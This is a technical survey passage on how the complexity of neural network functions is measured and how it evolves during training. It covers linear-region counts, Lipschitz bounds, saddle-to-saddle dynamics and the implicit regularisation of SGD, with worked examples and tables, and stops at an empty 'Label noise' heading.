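In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measure local complexity (LC) by counting the units whose boundaries pass close to a data point. From a data point x, they move a distance r forwards and backwards along each of P random, mutually perpendicular directions. The resulting 2P points are the corners of a cross-polytope, which is a square in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. They feed the corners through the network and check the sign of each unit's input. If a unit is on at some corners and off at others, its boundary passes through the shape. The LC is the number of such units, averaged over many data points.

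This test is exact for the first layer, because a hyperplane passes through the shape exactly when the shape has corners on both sides of it. In deeper layers, the test can miss a bent boundary that enters and leaves the shape between the corners. The network also stretches the shape from layer to layer. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large r but stayed low for r up to 0.014. Humayun and colleagues used 25 directions around 1,024 points, with r = 0.005 for convolutional networks and 0.0001 for ResNet18. They reported that boundaries, measured this way, move away from the data late in training. LC values are comparable only for the same P and r, and a network with more units has more boundaries to count.

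Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define LC as an expected density. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which blurs the position of each boundary. They then take the expected amount of boundary inside a tiny ball around x, divide it by the ball's volume, and average over the data. Suppose unit i is on when its weighted input zᵢ(x) exceeds a threshold βᵢ. Their formula is

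LC = Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1ᵢ(x) ],

where E averages over the data and the noise, and ρᵢ is the bell curve with mean βᵢ and standard deviation σ. The last factor is 1 if a path of active units leads from unit i to the output, and 0 otherwise. A unit contributes most when x lies close to its boundary, which makes ρᵢ large. The gradient converts a density of thresholds into a density of boundaries per unit of distance.

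Patel and Montúfar calculate this for a single unit, f(x) = v·max(0, wx − β), which bends at x = β/w. The density of boundaries at x is |w|·ρ(wx). With w = 1, β = 0 and σ = 0.1, the density is about 4 at the bend and 0.04 at a distance of 0.3. It integrates to 1 because there is one bend. The density doesn't depend on the output weight v, so making the function steeper by raising v doesn't change LC.

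But this LC depends on the network's parameters as well as its function. Doubling w and halving v leaves the function unchanged but raises the density at the bend to about 8, because the same noise now moves the bend only half as far. This rescaling doesn't change the count used by Humayun and colleagues, since doubling a unit's input doesn't change the input's sign. However, their count also depends on the parameters, because it includes units whose outgoing weights are all zero, even though these units have no effect on the output.

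### Few boundaries and small slopes

Patel and Montúfar also prove a link between LC and steepness. They write TV for the average norm of the output's gradient over the data. They call it total variation, but it differs from total variation along paths, and from GC, which averages the squared norm. Their bound is

TV · L·c / max C_ℓ − ξ − R ≤ LC.

Here L is the number of layers, and C_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer ℓ. The constant c depends on the noise, and ξ and R are correction terms. R accounts for units that can't affect the output, and Patel and Montúfar found no such units in a reasonably wide network.

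The proof uses the chain rule to show that the gradient of the output is at most C_ℓ times the summed gradients of the units in layer ℓ. Adding this up over the layers bounds TV by the summed gradients of all the units. LC is the same sum with each term weighted by ρᵢ, so if LC is small, the gradients must be small too, up to the corrections.

So a network with few boundaries near the data should also be fairly flat there, provided its later layers are not steep. This condition matters because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies TV by ten without changing LC. The bound still holds only because every C_ℓ also grows tenfold. In one MNIST experiment, TV spiked late in training while LC fell, which Patel and Montúfar attribute to larger Lipschitz constants.

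The constant c is another weakness of the bound. It equals e^(−η²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)), where η is a free parameter. The correction ξ is small compared with the main term only when η is large, which makes c tiny. With η = 1 and σ = 0.05 (the σ in one of the paper's illustrations), c is about 10⁻⁸⁶. The bound helps explain why LC and steepness often fall together, but it can't be used to estimate one from the other.

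### Frequencies and compressibility

LC needs units that switch on and off. Two other measures need only the function's values, so they work for any architecture. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, used both to compare random networks of different designs. They evaluate the network on a regular grid of inputs and split the result into waves. If aₖ is the coefficient of the wave with frequency k, the Fourier complexity is

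Σ k|aₖ| / Σ |aₖ|, with both sums running from k = 1 to the highest frequency the grid can resolve.

The function sin(x) + sin(9x) has a Fourier complexity of 5, and multiplying the function by a thousand doesn't change its complexity. A variant replaces the waves with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each order, and averages the order instead of the frequency.

Lempel–Ziv compressibility treats the outputs on the grid as a string of symbols. A common version of the algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into the shortest pieces that have not appeared before. It cuts 0000000000 into 0, 00, 000 and 0000, and 0100011011 into 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The number of pieces measures the complexity, which is four for the first string and six for the second. Continuous outputs have to be rounded first, or almost every symbol would be new.

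Teney and colleagues found that these measures correlate closely on random networks with two inputs. For images, a full grid is infeasible, since even ten points per axis would mean 10³⁰⁷² inputs for CIFAR-10. For larger networks, researchers therefore have to measure the function along lines or on small slices of the input space.

Frequencies also show what GC measures. Let f be a function that repeats every 2π, and write it as a sum of waves,

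f(x) = Σ cₖ e^(ikx).

Differentiating multiplies each coefficient by ik. Parseval's identity states that the mean square of a function equals the sum of its squared coefficients. Applied to the slope, it gives

mean of f′(x)² = Σ k²|cₖ|².

The left-hand side is the Dirichlet energy per unit length, and it weights each frequency by its square. A wave of height 1 and frequency 1 has the same mean squared slope, ½, as a ripple of height 0.01 and frequency 100, but their Fourier complexities are 1 and 100. GC therefore increases with both the frequency and the size of an oscillation, and it can be the same for a large slow wave and a small fast one.

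### A steep line and a shallow zigzag

The measures conflict most clearly when we compare the line f(x) = 10x with a zigzag that has 100 evenly spaced bends and slopes alternating between 0.1 and −0.1. Both functions are defined on the interval from 0 to 1, with data spread evenly along it.

| Measure | Line | Zigzag | Effect of multiplying the output by c > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared slope (GC) | 100 | 0.01 | multiplied by c² |
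| Largest slope (Lipschitz constant) | 10 | 0.1 | multiplied by c |
| Total variation | 10 | 0.1 | multiplied by c |
| Bends per unit length | 0 | 100 | unchanged |
| Fourier complexity, frequencies up to 100 | about 20 | about 50 | unchanged |

The line is ten thousand times as complex as the zigzag by GC, but it has no bends, so it is as simple as a function can be by that measure. Multiplying the zigzag by 1,000 raises its mean squared slope to 10,000, which makes its GC higher than the line's without adding any bends.

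The line's Fourier complexity of 20 looks high for such a simple function because Fourier analysis treats the interval as one cycle of a repeating pattern. The line therefore seems to drop from 10 to 0 at the end of each cycle, and a sudden drop requires high frequencies. The Chebyshev version avoids this and gives the line a complexity of 1. Lempel–Ziv complexity depends on how the function's values are rounded. The zigzag never rises above 0.001, so rounding to two decimal places turns it into a constant. Rounding in proportion to the function's range would preserve the zigzag and make the result independent of scale.

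Bend counts don't depend on the function's scale, which is an advantage for classifiers because their logits can grow without changing the predicted classes. However, bend counts also ignore the size of each bend. A change of slope from 1 to 1.0001 counts as much as a change from 1 to −100, so a network can have many linear regions and still be almost exactly linear. Bend counts also don't apply directly to networks that use smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU, which is common in transformers. These networks have no linear regions, although Humayun and colleagues still count sign changes in these units.

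Dividing the mean squared slope by the variance of the output gives a slope-based measure that does not depend on the output's scale. By Parseval's identity, this ratio for a repeating function equals its average squared frequency, with each frequency weighted by its share of the variance. The ratio is 12 for the line and about 122,000 for the zigzag.

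## How complexity rises while a network fits its data

At the start of training, a network with small random weights may already have over a thousand linear regions, but its output is almost constant, so its geometric complexity (GC), which measures steepness, is close to zero. The network has to become steeper to give clearly different outputs for different inputs.

The rise is easiest to see in an experiment where Dherin and colleagues fitted a curve to ten points on a parabola. They trained a network with three layers of 300 ReLU units by SGD, without any added penalty, and plotted the curve at eight moments between step 1 and step 30,000. The curve began nearly flat and lengthened, and by the end its length was close to that of the shortest curve through all ten points.

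The evidence that the curve also stayed short at the earlier stages is visual, and the target makes the final stage hard to interpret. The shortest curve through the points joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and it also has the lowest Dirichlet energy. For ten evenly spaced points on y = x² between −1 and 1, this curve has a mean squared slope of 1.317, compared with 1.333 for the parabola, so a network that favours short curves would look almost the same as one that recovers the parabola.

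### Growth of steepness in classifiers

Khromov and Singh measured how the Lipschitz constant of classifiers changes during training. Their smallest experiments used MNIST1D, an artificial dataset of 4,000 training examples, each a list of 40 numbers labeled with one of ten classes. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of either 256 or 65,536 units, four times each. The lower Lipschitz bound, the steepest slope at any training point, grew 63-fold in the narrow network and 40-fold in the wide one. The upper bound, the product of the layers' norms, grew 66-fold in the narrow network and 10-fold in the wide.

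In one run of the narrow network, the lower bound was 0.37 before training, 1.3 after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. From epoch 2,500, the bound grew roughly as the square root of training time. The slow start is partly due to the learning rate, which rose from almost zero to its full value over the first 2,500 epochs.

To check larger networks, Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50 on ImageNet three times for 90 epochs. They also followed one run of a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of small patches, and measured its slopes on 50,000 photographs. They say both experiments confirm the trend. The ResNet50 bound was still rising over the last 30 epochs, when the learning rate was a hundredth of its initial value. They fitted a power of 0.49 to this period, again close to a square root, but the fit covers only four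 checkpoints and a rise of about 22%.

Some of this growth comes from the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the logits grow. For a correctly classified example, the loss is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin of the correct logit. If gradient descent acts on m directly, then

dm/dt = e^(−m), so m = log(t + constant).

The margin never stops growing, although late in training a tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to it.

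But cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation. Khromov and Singh repeated the MNIST1D experiment with squared error, which has fixed targets of 0 and 1, and the lower bound rose too. To their surprise, it ended only marginally lower than with cross-entropy. Fixed targets also require some steepness, because a function that outputs 0 at one point and 1 at another 0.1 away must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere between them.

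### Learning one mode at a time

The rise in steepness need not be smooth, and simple-first learning predicts that it comes in stages. The mechanism is easiest to follow in a network with two layers and no ReLU units,

f(x) = VUx,

where U and V are the two weight matrices. Suppose the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The best linear map from inputs to outputs then splits into modes. Each mode takes one direction of the input to one direction of the output and multiplies it by a strength σ.

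Let u and v be the weights of the two layers along one mode, so that the network's current strength there is s = uv. Zhang, Saxe and Latham give equations for this kind of network under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps. If the starting weights line up with the modes, the equations reduce to

du/dt = v(σ − s) and dv/dt = u(σ − s).

The product rule gives ds/dt = (u² + v²)(σ − s). If the two layers also start with equal weights, then u² + v² = 2s, and

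ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

A mode with a tiny s grows very slowly at first, because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weight. It then grows exponentially at the rate 2σ and levels off as s approaches σ. The solution from a starting value s₀ is

s(t) = σ / (1 + (σ/s₀ − 1)e^(−2σt)),

which reaches half its final size at t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ).

If two modes with σ = 3 and σ = 1 both start at 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its final strength at t = 1.33 and the weak one at t = 3.45. The function is linear, so its GC is the sum of the squared strengths.

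| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | GC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 8.68 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 9.08 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 9.56 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 0.00 |

GC therefore steps from 0 to 9 and then to 10. At t = 2, the network is close to the best single-mode map, and it adds the second mode only later.

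The stages depend on the network having two layers and starting with small weights. A single-layer network trained on the same data follows ds/dt = σ − s, so both modes reach half their final size at t = 0.69. In the two-layer network, reducing s₀ from one thousandth to one millionth widens the gap between the two half-way times from 2.1 to 4.4. With s₀ = 0.5, the gap is less than 0.3 and the stages merge.

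"Simple" here means using few modes, even if the slope is steep. The network learns the steeper of the two modes first, and that mode accounts for nine tenths of the final GC.

### From linear networks to other architectures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham extend this account to networks with ReLU units, convolutional filters or attention heads. Their central concept is the saddle, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions, like the top of a mountain pass. The linear example has one saddle at zero and another where the network has learned only the strong mode. Training slows near each saddle, which produces plateaus in the loss.

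First, wide networks inherit stationary points from narrow ones. If a one-unit network can't improve any further and we add a second unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the function stays the same and the gradient is still zero. But the loss can usually fall once the new unit's weights start to grow, so the best solution of a narrow network typically becomes a saddle of a wider one.

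The second part concerns the routes between saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. With ReLU units, the same happens if one unit's weights are a positive multiple of the other's. A unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. A network that starts exactly on such a route can't use its full width.

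Random starting weights never lie exactly on a route, so the theory also has to explain why training approaches one. Zhang and colleagues find two mechanisms. In the first, which applies when a unit's output is linear in its incoming weights, every unit's weights grow fastest in the direction of the strongest mode. If the initial weights have size ε and the two strongest modes have strengths σ₁ and σ₂, the remaining weights are only about ε^(1 − σ₂/σ₁) by the time those along the strongest mode reach ordinary size. For strengths of 3 and 1, that is ε^(2/3).

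The other mechanism applies when the output is quadratic in the weights, as in a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax step. Growth then resembles dv/dt = v², whose solution is

v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

If two units start at 0.02 and 0.01, the larger reaches 1 at t = 49, when the smaller is still below 0.02. A small initial advantage is enough for one attention head to learn long before the others.

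The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Making all the strengths equal removes the intermediate plateaus in a linear network, because every mode grows at the same speed. In simplified attention, it only shortens the plateaus, because the stages come from differences between the starting weights. Adding heads also shortens them, because the largest starting values are then closer together. Adding units to a linear network has little effect on its plateaus.

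The results on stationary points and routes cover deep networks and many kinds of unit, but the analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights, trained with squared loss and very small steps. Some of these arguments are heuristic. For ReLU networks, the evidence that training moves from saddle to saddle in this way comes mainly from simulations. Networks of tanh units, which are nearly linear for small inputs, start along a single direction but don't generally go on to visit the expected saddles. Large random starting weights usually remove the stages. With starting weights of intermediate size, the plateaus are faint, though the solutions still become more complex in roughly the same order.

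Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved part of this account for deep ReLU networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. They showed that along the best direction for leaving the saddle at zero, the largest singular value of the weights in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which guarantees a factor of only 2 in layer 16. They suggest, but do not prove, that the network then visits further saddles. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) found a similar first stage in attention models with starting weights of size ε. The outer weight matrices settle into a one-mode structure after a time proportional to log(1/ε), while the weights that control attention stay near zero. The half-way time in the linear example depends on the starting size in the same way.

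### Low frequencies and simple statistics

Functions can also be ordered from simple to complex by frequency. Rahaman and colleagues reported in 2019 that ReLU networks fit the low frequencies of a target before the high ones, which they called spectral bias. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarises one explanation, which comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks. Such a network performs kernel regression, a classical method that fits the data with a fixed set of basic shapes. The error along each shape k shrinks with training time t as e^(−λₖt), where the number λₖ sets how fast the network learns that shape. For common architectures, the smooth shapes have the largest λₖ, so the network learns them fastest.

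Suppose the target is sin(x) + sin(9x), and λₖ falls as 1/k², so that the fast wave takes 81 times as long to learn. When the network has fitted 99% of the slow wave, it has fitted under 6% of the fast one. The mean squared error has fallen by 55%, but the mean squared slope is only about 0.6, compared with 41 at the end. Almost all of the rise in GC happens after this point, whereas in the linear network most of it happened in the first stage. So even if training always learned simple parts first, GC would not have to follow one particular curve.

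A third kind of order concerns the data. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt built imitations of CIFAR-10 that preserve different amounts of its structure. The crudest draws each class from a Gaussian distribution that matches only the averages and covariances (how pixel values vary together). Two closer imitations use images from generative neural networks. Refinetti and colleagues trained ResNet18 separately on each imitation and on the real images, from the same starting weights, and tested every version on real CIFAR-10 images.

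The network trained on the Gaussian imitation matched the accuracy of the one trained on real images for about 50 steps. With the better imitations, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Early in training, therefore, training on photographs gives no better accuracy than training on coloured noise with the same averages and covariances. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in a vision transformer and in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so the order does not depend on random starting weights.

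However, a network can learn in this order without its function becoming more complex. In the same work, a single artificial neuron first used the class averages, then the covariances, and then finer statistics, but its class boundary remained a straight line and changed only in angle. The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence about which features of the data matter early in training, but it does not measure geometric complexity.

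### Estimating steepness from the movement of the weights

Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, estimated steepness without computing Jacobians, from the training steps themselves. The first layer computes W₁x + b₁, so a change in the bias b₁ affects the rest of the network in the same way as a change in the input. For a network with one output, the chain rule gives

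∇ₓf = W₁ᵀ · ∂f/∂b₁.

Suppose each step of SGD uses a single example, with learning rate α. If e is the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the output (for squared loss, simply the prediction error), the bias moves a distance of α · e · ‖∂f/∂b₁‖. Dividing this distance by αe leaves ‖∂f/∂b₁‖, and therefore

slope/σ_max ≤ (distance the bias moves)/(αe) ≤ slope/σ_min,

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of W₁. For example, let α be 0.1 and the error 0.01, and let the bias move by 0.005. The normalised distance is 5. If the singular values of W₁ run from 0.5 to 2, the slope at that example lies between 2.5 and 10.

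Loukas and colleagues sum these inequalities over many steps to show that the total normalised distance gives upper and lower bounds on the total slope at the training points SGD visited. If the normalised steps stay below some value φ late in training, the slope at the training points is, with high probability, at most φσ_max. This bound can be far tighter than a product of layer norms because it contains only one layer's norm.

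The distance from the starting weights has to be divided by the error to be useful as a measure of complexity, because a steep network that fits its data almost perfectly hardly moves, while a gentle one with large errors can move a long way. σ_min may also be close to zero, and then even a large normalised distance guarantees very little steepness. For classifiers, the slope in the theorem is the slope of the predicted probability, which can be flat where the logits are steep.

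Khromov and Singh derived a related upper bound on the network's steepness from the movement of all its weights. The bound equals the initial steepness plus a multiple of the total distance the weights have moved, and the multiple depends on how strongly the output responds to the weights. The bound rises throughout training, but because it only limits how steep the network can be, the network could stay flat while its weights keep moving.

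### Does a harder target make the function more complex?

If a network becomes only as complex as the data require, harder data should produce a more complex function. Khromov and Singh found this when they varied the number of MNIST1D examples from 100 to 4,000. The lower Lipschitz bound grew roughly as the number of examples to the power 0.37, or about fourfold over that range.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, found a limit to this pattern when they counted linear regions. They scattered points at random over a square, gave them random labels, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. Because the labels are random, each extra point makes the target harder to fit. They counted every region that overlapped the square and averaged the counts over five runs.

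| Training points | Before training | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 44 | 41 |

The number of regions started well above zero and, for every sample size, fell by between 11% and 31% during the first ten epochs. It then rose well above its initial value for samples of up to 1,000 points, with the highest count at 500, but collapsed for 5,000 and 10,000. The network has only about 2,300 weights, so it had little chance of memorising 10,000 random labels, and the plots for that case show no useful class boundary.

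The table's columns are hard to compare because an epoch contains more steps when there are more data. With batches of 32, 50,000 epochs on 200 points take about 350,000 steps, and 1,000 epochs on 10,000 points take about 313,000. The counts after that much training were 2,436 and 44, so the number of steps doesn't explain the collapse.

The choice of optimiser explains part of it. After 10,000 epochs of training on 5,000 points, Qi and colleagues counted 452 regions with Adam, their standard method, and 962 with SGD. They place both in the collapsed regime, but 962 is only 16% below the initial count. In three dimensions, they followed training for only 100 epochs and saw a milder effect. A network of the same size began with about 12,660 regions and ended with 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000.

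Steepness shows a similar reversal. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose with the share of shuffled labels as long as the network could fit them, and then fell. Wider networks could fit more noise before the fall began. Khromov and Singh explain the fall with an extreme case in which the labels, +1 and −1, are pure noise and the network can't memorise them. Its best prediction under squared loss is then zero everywhere, and that function has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

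Complexity therefore tracks how much of the target the network fits, not how difficult the target is. A low value can mean that the task was easy or that the network failed to learn it, so complexity is hard to interpret without the training error.

### How simple is the end point?

Steepness has to rise in any run that starts from a nearly flat function and fits varied labels. This is true whether training ends at the flattest function that fits the data or at one that oscillates wildly between the data points. In the two-layer linear network, for example, if the strong mode had σ = 300 instead of 3, GC would still climb in two stages, but it would end at 90,001. Only one linear map fits such data exactly, so the stages can't reflect a preference for simple final functions. The learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affect how far steepness climbs.

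To judge how complex the trained network is, we have to compare it with other functions that fit the data equally well. We can do this for the Lipschitz constant. For each pair of training points, we divide the distance between the network's outputs by the distance between the inputs. No function with the same outputs at those points can have a Lipschitz constant below the largest ratio, and Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees that some function has exactly that constant.

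Khromov and Singh calculated this largest ratio for one run of their narrow MNIST1D network, as another estimate of the Lipschitz constant. After 3,000 epochs the ratio was 4.26 and the steepest slope at a training point was 5.78, so the network was at least 1.36 times as steep as its outputs required. After 50,000 epochs the two numbers were 8.84 and 19.39, a factor of 2.2. Enlarging the logits multiplies both numbers equally, so growing confidence alone can't explain the rise from 1.36 to 2.2. Near its training data, the network's steepness stayed within a small factor of that of the flattest function with the same outputs, but that factor grew during training.

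## What keeps complexity low during training

Khromov and Singh trained a narrow network on MNIST1D with cross-entropy loss, which has no term that penalises steepness, and they added no such penalty. The network still ended up only 2.2 times as steep at its training points as its outputs required. The architecture, the starting weights or the training procedure must therefore have kept the steepness low. When the training procedure does this, the effect is a form of implicit regularisation. In the leading theories, it arises because gradient descent moves in steps instead of flowing smoothly downhill.

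### The penalty hidden in a gradient step

A gradient step follows the slope of the loss at its starting point, although the slope changes along the way. We can compare a step of learning rate η with a smooth flow, lasting a time η, down a slightly different loss L + ηR. The flow moves the weights by

−η∇L − η²∇R + (η²/2)H∇L

plus smaller terms, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The step moves them by −η∇L, so the two agree if ∇R = ½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, which means that R = ¼‖∇L‖². The step therefore behaves like a flow down

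L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

For L = ½θ² and η = 0.1, one gradient descent step multiplies θ by 0.9. Gradient flow for time η multiplies θ by 0.9048 on L and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

Dherin and colleagues use this hidden penalty to argue that SGD keeps geometric complexity (GC) low. Take a network with one output and squared error. The gradient of the loss at an example x is ε(x)∇_θf(x), where ε(x) is the prediction error and ∇_θf(x) measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. For a batch of B examples,

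‖∇L‖² = (1/B²) Σ ε(x)²‖∇_θf(x)‖² + (1/B²) Σ ε(x)ε(x′) ∇_θf(x)·∇_θf(x′),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different examples. The first sum penalises sensitivity to the weights. Written as an average over the batch, it enters the modified loss with strength η/(4B), so the pressure should grow with the learning rate and shrink with the batch size.

The argument requires the second sum to be positive, or small compared with the first, which isn't always the case. For example, suppose a batch consists of two identical pictures labelled 0 and 1, and the network outputs 0.5 for both. The errors are 0.5 and −0.5, so the gradients cancel and the penalty is zero however sensitive the output is.

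Classifiers also have cross terms between the logits of a single example, and these can cancel too. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can make GC much larger without changing the probabilities or the loss, so the hidden penalty can't limit that function.

The penalty also contains the squared error, so it is zero for every function that fits the data exactly. It can influence which of those functions training reaches only while some error remains. Dherin and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that the pressure is strongest where errors are large, such as at the start of training.

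### From sensitivity to weights to sensitivity to inputs

GC measures sensitivity to the inputs, so the argument must also relate input gradients to parameter gradients. For a network with one output, let W and b be the weights and biases of the first layer, and let p = ∂f/∂b. Loukas and colleagues relied on the identity ∇ₓf = Wᵀp for their estimate. The chain rule also gives ∂f/∂W = pxᵀ.

The derivatives with respect to b and W have a combined squared norm of ‖p‖²(1 + ‖x‖²), while ‖Wᵀp‖ is at most σ_max(W)·‖p‖, where σ_max is the largest singular value. Hence

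‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ [σ_max(W)² / (1 + ‖x‖²)] · (‖∂f/∂W‖² + ‖∂f/∂b‖²).

For example, if x has norm 3 and σ_max(W) is 2, the squared slope is at most 0.4 times the squared sensitivity to the first layer's weights and biases.

The same reasoning works for a later layer i if we replace x with hᵢ₋₁(x), the output of the layers before it, and include the Jacobian of those layers. Adding up the layers gives what Dherin and colleagues call the transfer theorem. For a network with L layers, d inputs and k outputs,

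‖J(x)‖_F² ≤ ‖∇_θf(x)‖_F² / (T₁² + … + T_L²),

where

Tᵢ² = (1 + ‖hᵢ₋₁(x)‖²) / [min(d,k) · σ_max(Wᵢ)² · σ_max(∇ₓhᵢ₋₁(x))²].

For the first layer, h₀(x) is x. The theorem in the main text has hᵢ where it should have hᵢ₋₁, as in the proof. The factor min(d,k) is also unnecessary. The Frobenius norm of a product is at most the Frobenius norm of one matrix times the spectral norms of the others, so the one-layer argument extends to several outputs without this factor. Removing it makes the bound ten times tighter for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

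The theorem limits GC only if the T's stay large enough. Consider f(x) = vwx at x = 1, with two weights and no biases. The squared sensitivity to the weights is v² + w², and GC is v²w². If both weights grow from 1 to 3, the squared sensitivity rises from 2 to 18, while GC rises from 1 to 81. Dherin and colleagues point out that the layers' spectral norms tend to grow during training unless something restrains them. The link between sensitivity to the weights and GC is therefore likely to weaken over time.

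Training can also reduce the network's sensitivity to its weights without changing the function it computes. The network computes f(x) = x, with a GC of 1, both when v = 10 and w = 0.1 and when v = w = 1, but the squared sensitivity is 100.01 in the first case and 2 in the second.

The proof covers only fully connected layers. A convolutional network applies each filter at many places in an image, and the effects of changing the filter can cancel between places. Low sensitivity to the filter's weights therefore doesn't guarantee low sensitivity to the pixels. The main experiments used ResNet18, which is convolutional, so they test the theory's prediction on a network that the theorem doesn't directly cover.

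### Learning rate and batch size

Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 using SGD without momentum, data augmentation or a learning-rate schedule. They tried five learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2 with batches of 512 images, and eight batch sizes from 8 to 1,024 with a learning rate of 0.2. They ran each setting three times, and all the networks reached zero training loss. Higher learning rates consistently gave lower GC and higher test accuracy, and so did smaller batches.

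The same pattern appeared in fully connected networks on MNIST and in ResNet18 trained with momentum. It also held in a more realistic training setup that combined a falling learning rate, randomly flipped images and a weight penalty, although the GC estimates were noisier.

The main experiments changed one setting at a time, so they are good evidence that the learning rate and batch size affect GC in these networks. Over 30,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.2 covers forty times as much gradient-flow time as 0.005. That should enlarge the logits and raise GC, but GC was lower, so longer training doesn't explain the learning-rate result. The batch-size result is harder to interpret because all those runs had 100,000 steps, so the network with batches of 8 saw each image 16 times, while the one with batches of 1,024 saw it 2,048 times.

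Test accuracy rose as GC fell, but these experiments can't show that one caused the other. They also don't show that the hidden penalty is the mechanism, because a different theory, based on stability, makes the same predictions about learning rate and batch size.

### Penalties added on purpose

Adding penalties to the loss tests the proposed mechanism more directly. Dherin and colleagues tried four penalties, each with an adjustable strength λ.

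| Penalty | Term added to the loss | Why GC should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (L2) | λ times the sum of the squared weights | The Jacobian is a product of weight matrices, and their entries shrink |
| Spectral | (λ/2) Σ σ_max(Wᵢ)² | The product bound on the Lipschitz constant falls |
| Flatness | λ‖∇L‖² on each batch | The hidden penalty becomes stronger |
| Jacobian | λ times the batch's GC | The loss penalises GC itself |

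In ResNet18, strengthening the weight, spectral or flatness penalty lowered GC. The flatness result is the most informative for the theory. At the learning rate of 0.02, the hidden penalty on the loss gradient had a coefficient of η/4 = 0.005. One set of runs kept this learning rate and added an explicit penalty with coefficients from 0.005 to 0.05, one to ten times as large, and GC fell. Penalising the loss gradient therefore lowers GC in this network, but the hidden penalty could still be too weak to account for the whole effect of the learning rate.

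For weight penalties, we can work out the effect exactly in a two-layer linear network f(x) = VUx. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, recover a known result: among all pairs of matrices with the same product, the smallest value of ½(‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²) is the sum of the product's singular values. A weight penalty of strength λ is therefore a penalty on the total strength of the network's modes. For a mode of true strength σ, the network minimises

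½(σ − s)² + λs,

which gives s = σ − λ, or zero if λ exceeds σ. Without a penalty, a network that learns modes of strength 3 and 1 has a GC of 10. With λ = 0.5 the strengths are 2.5 and 0.5, and GC is 6.5. With λ = 1 they are 2 and 0, so GC is 4 and the network ignores the weaker mode entirely. Part of the fall in GC comes from a worse fit, since the stronger mode also ends below its true strength.

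The effect is less direct in ResNet18 because its batch normalisation layers rescale the signals passing through them, so shrinking the weights just before such a layer leaves the network function almost unchanged.

The explanation for spectral penalties is also incomplete, because the product bound is usually far above the true Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh instead penalised the lower bound on this constant, recomputing it over the whole MNIST1D training set every epoch. The test loss improved although the product bound hardly changed, so a penalty on steepness can help a network without reducing the product bound. They found that the lower bound also fell in ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with stronger weight decay and with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

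The Jacobian penalty lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy in fully connected networks on MNIST. Dherin and colleagues saw the same effects in ResNet18, but the computation took so long that they trained only once at each penalty strength and stopped before test accuracy peaked.

Comparisons of GC also depend on when it is measured. For the weight, spectral and flatness penalties on CIFAR-10, the main comparison uses GC at the step where each network reached its highest test accuracy. GC generally rises during training, so a network that peaks earlier can seem simpler only because it has trained for less time. For example, if GC equalled the number of steps divided by 1,000 in two runs that peaked at steps 20,000 and 80,000, their reported values would be 20 and 80, even though both runs had the same GC at every step. Choosing the step by test accuracy also leaves out any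 later period in which the network memorises difficult examples. The main results on learning rate and batch size avoid both problems because they show full training curves.

### Label noise

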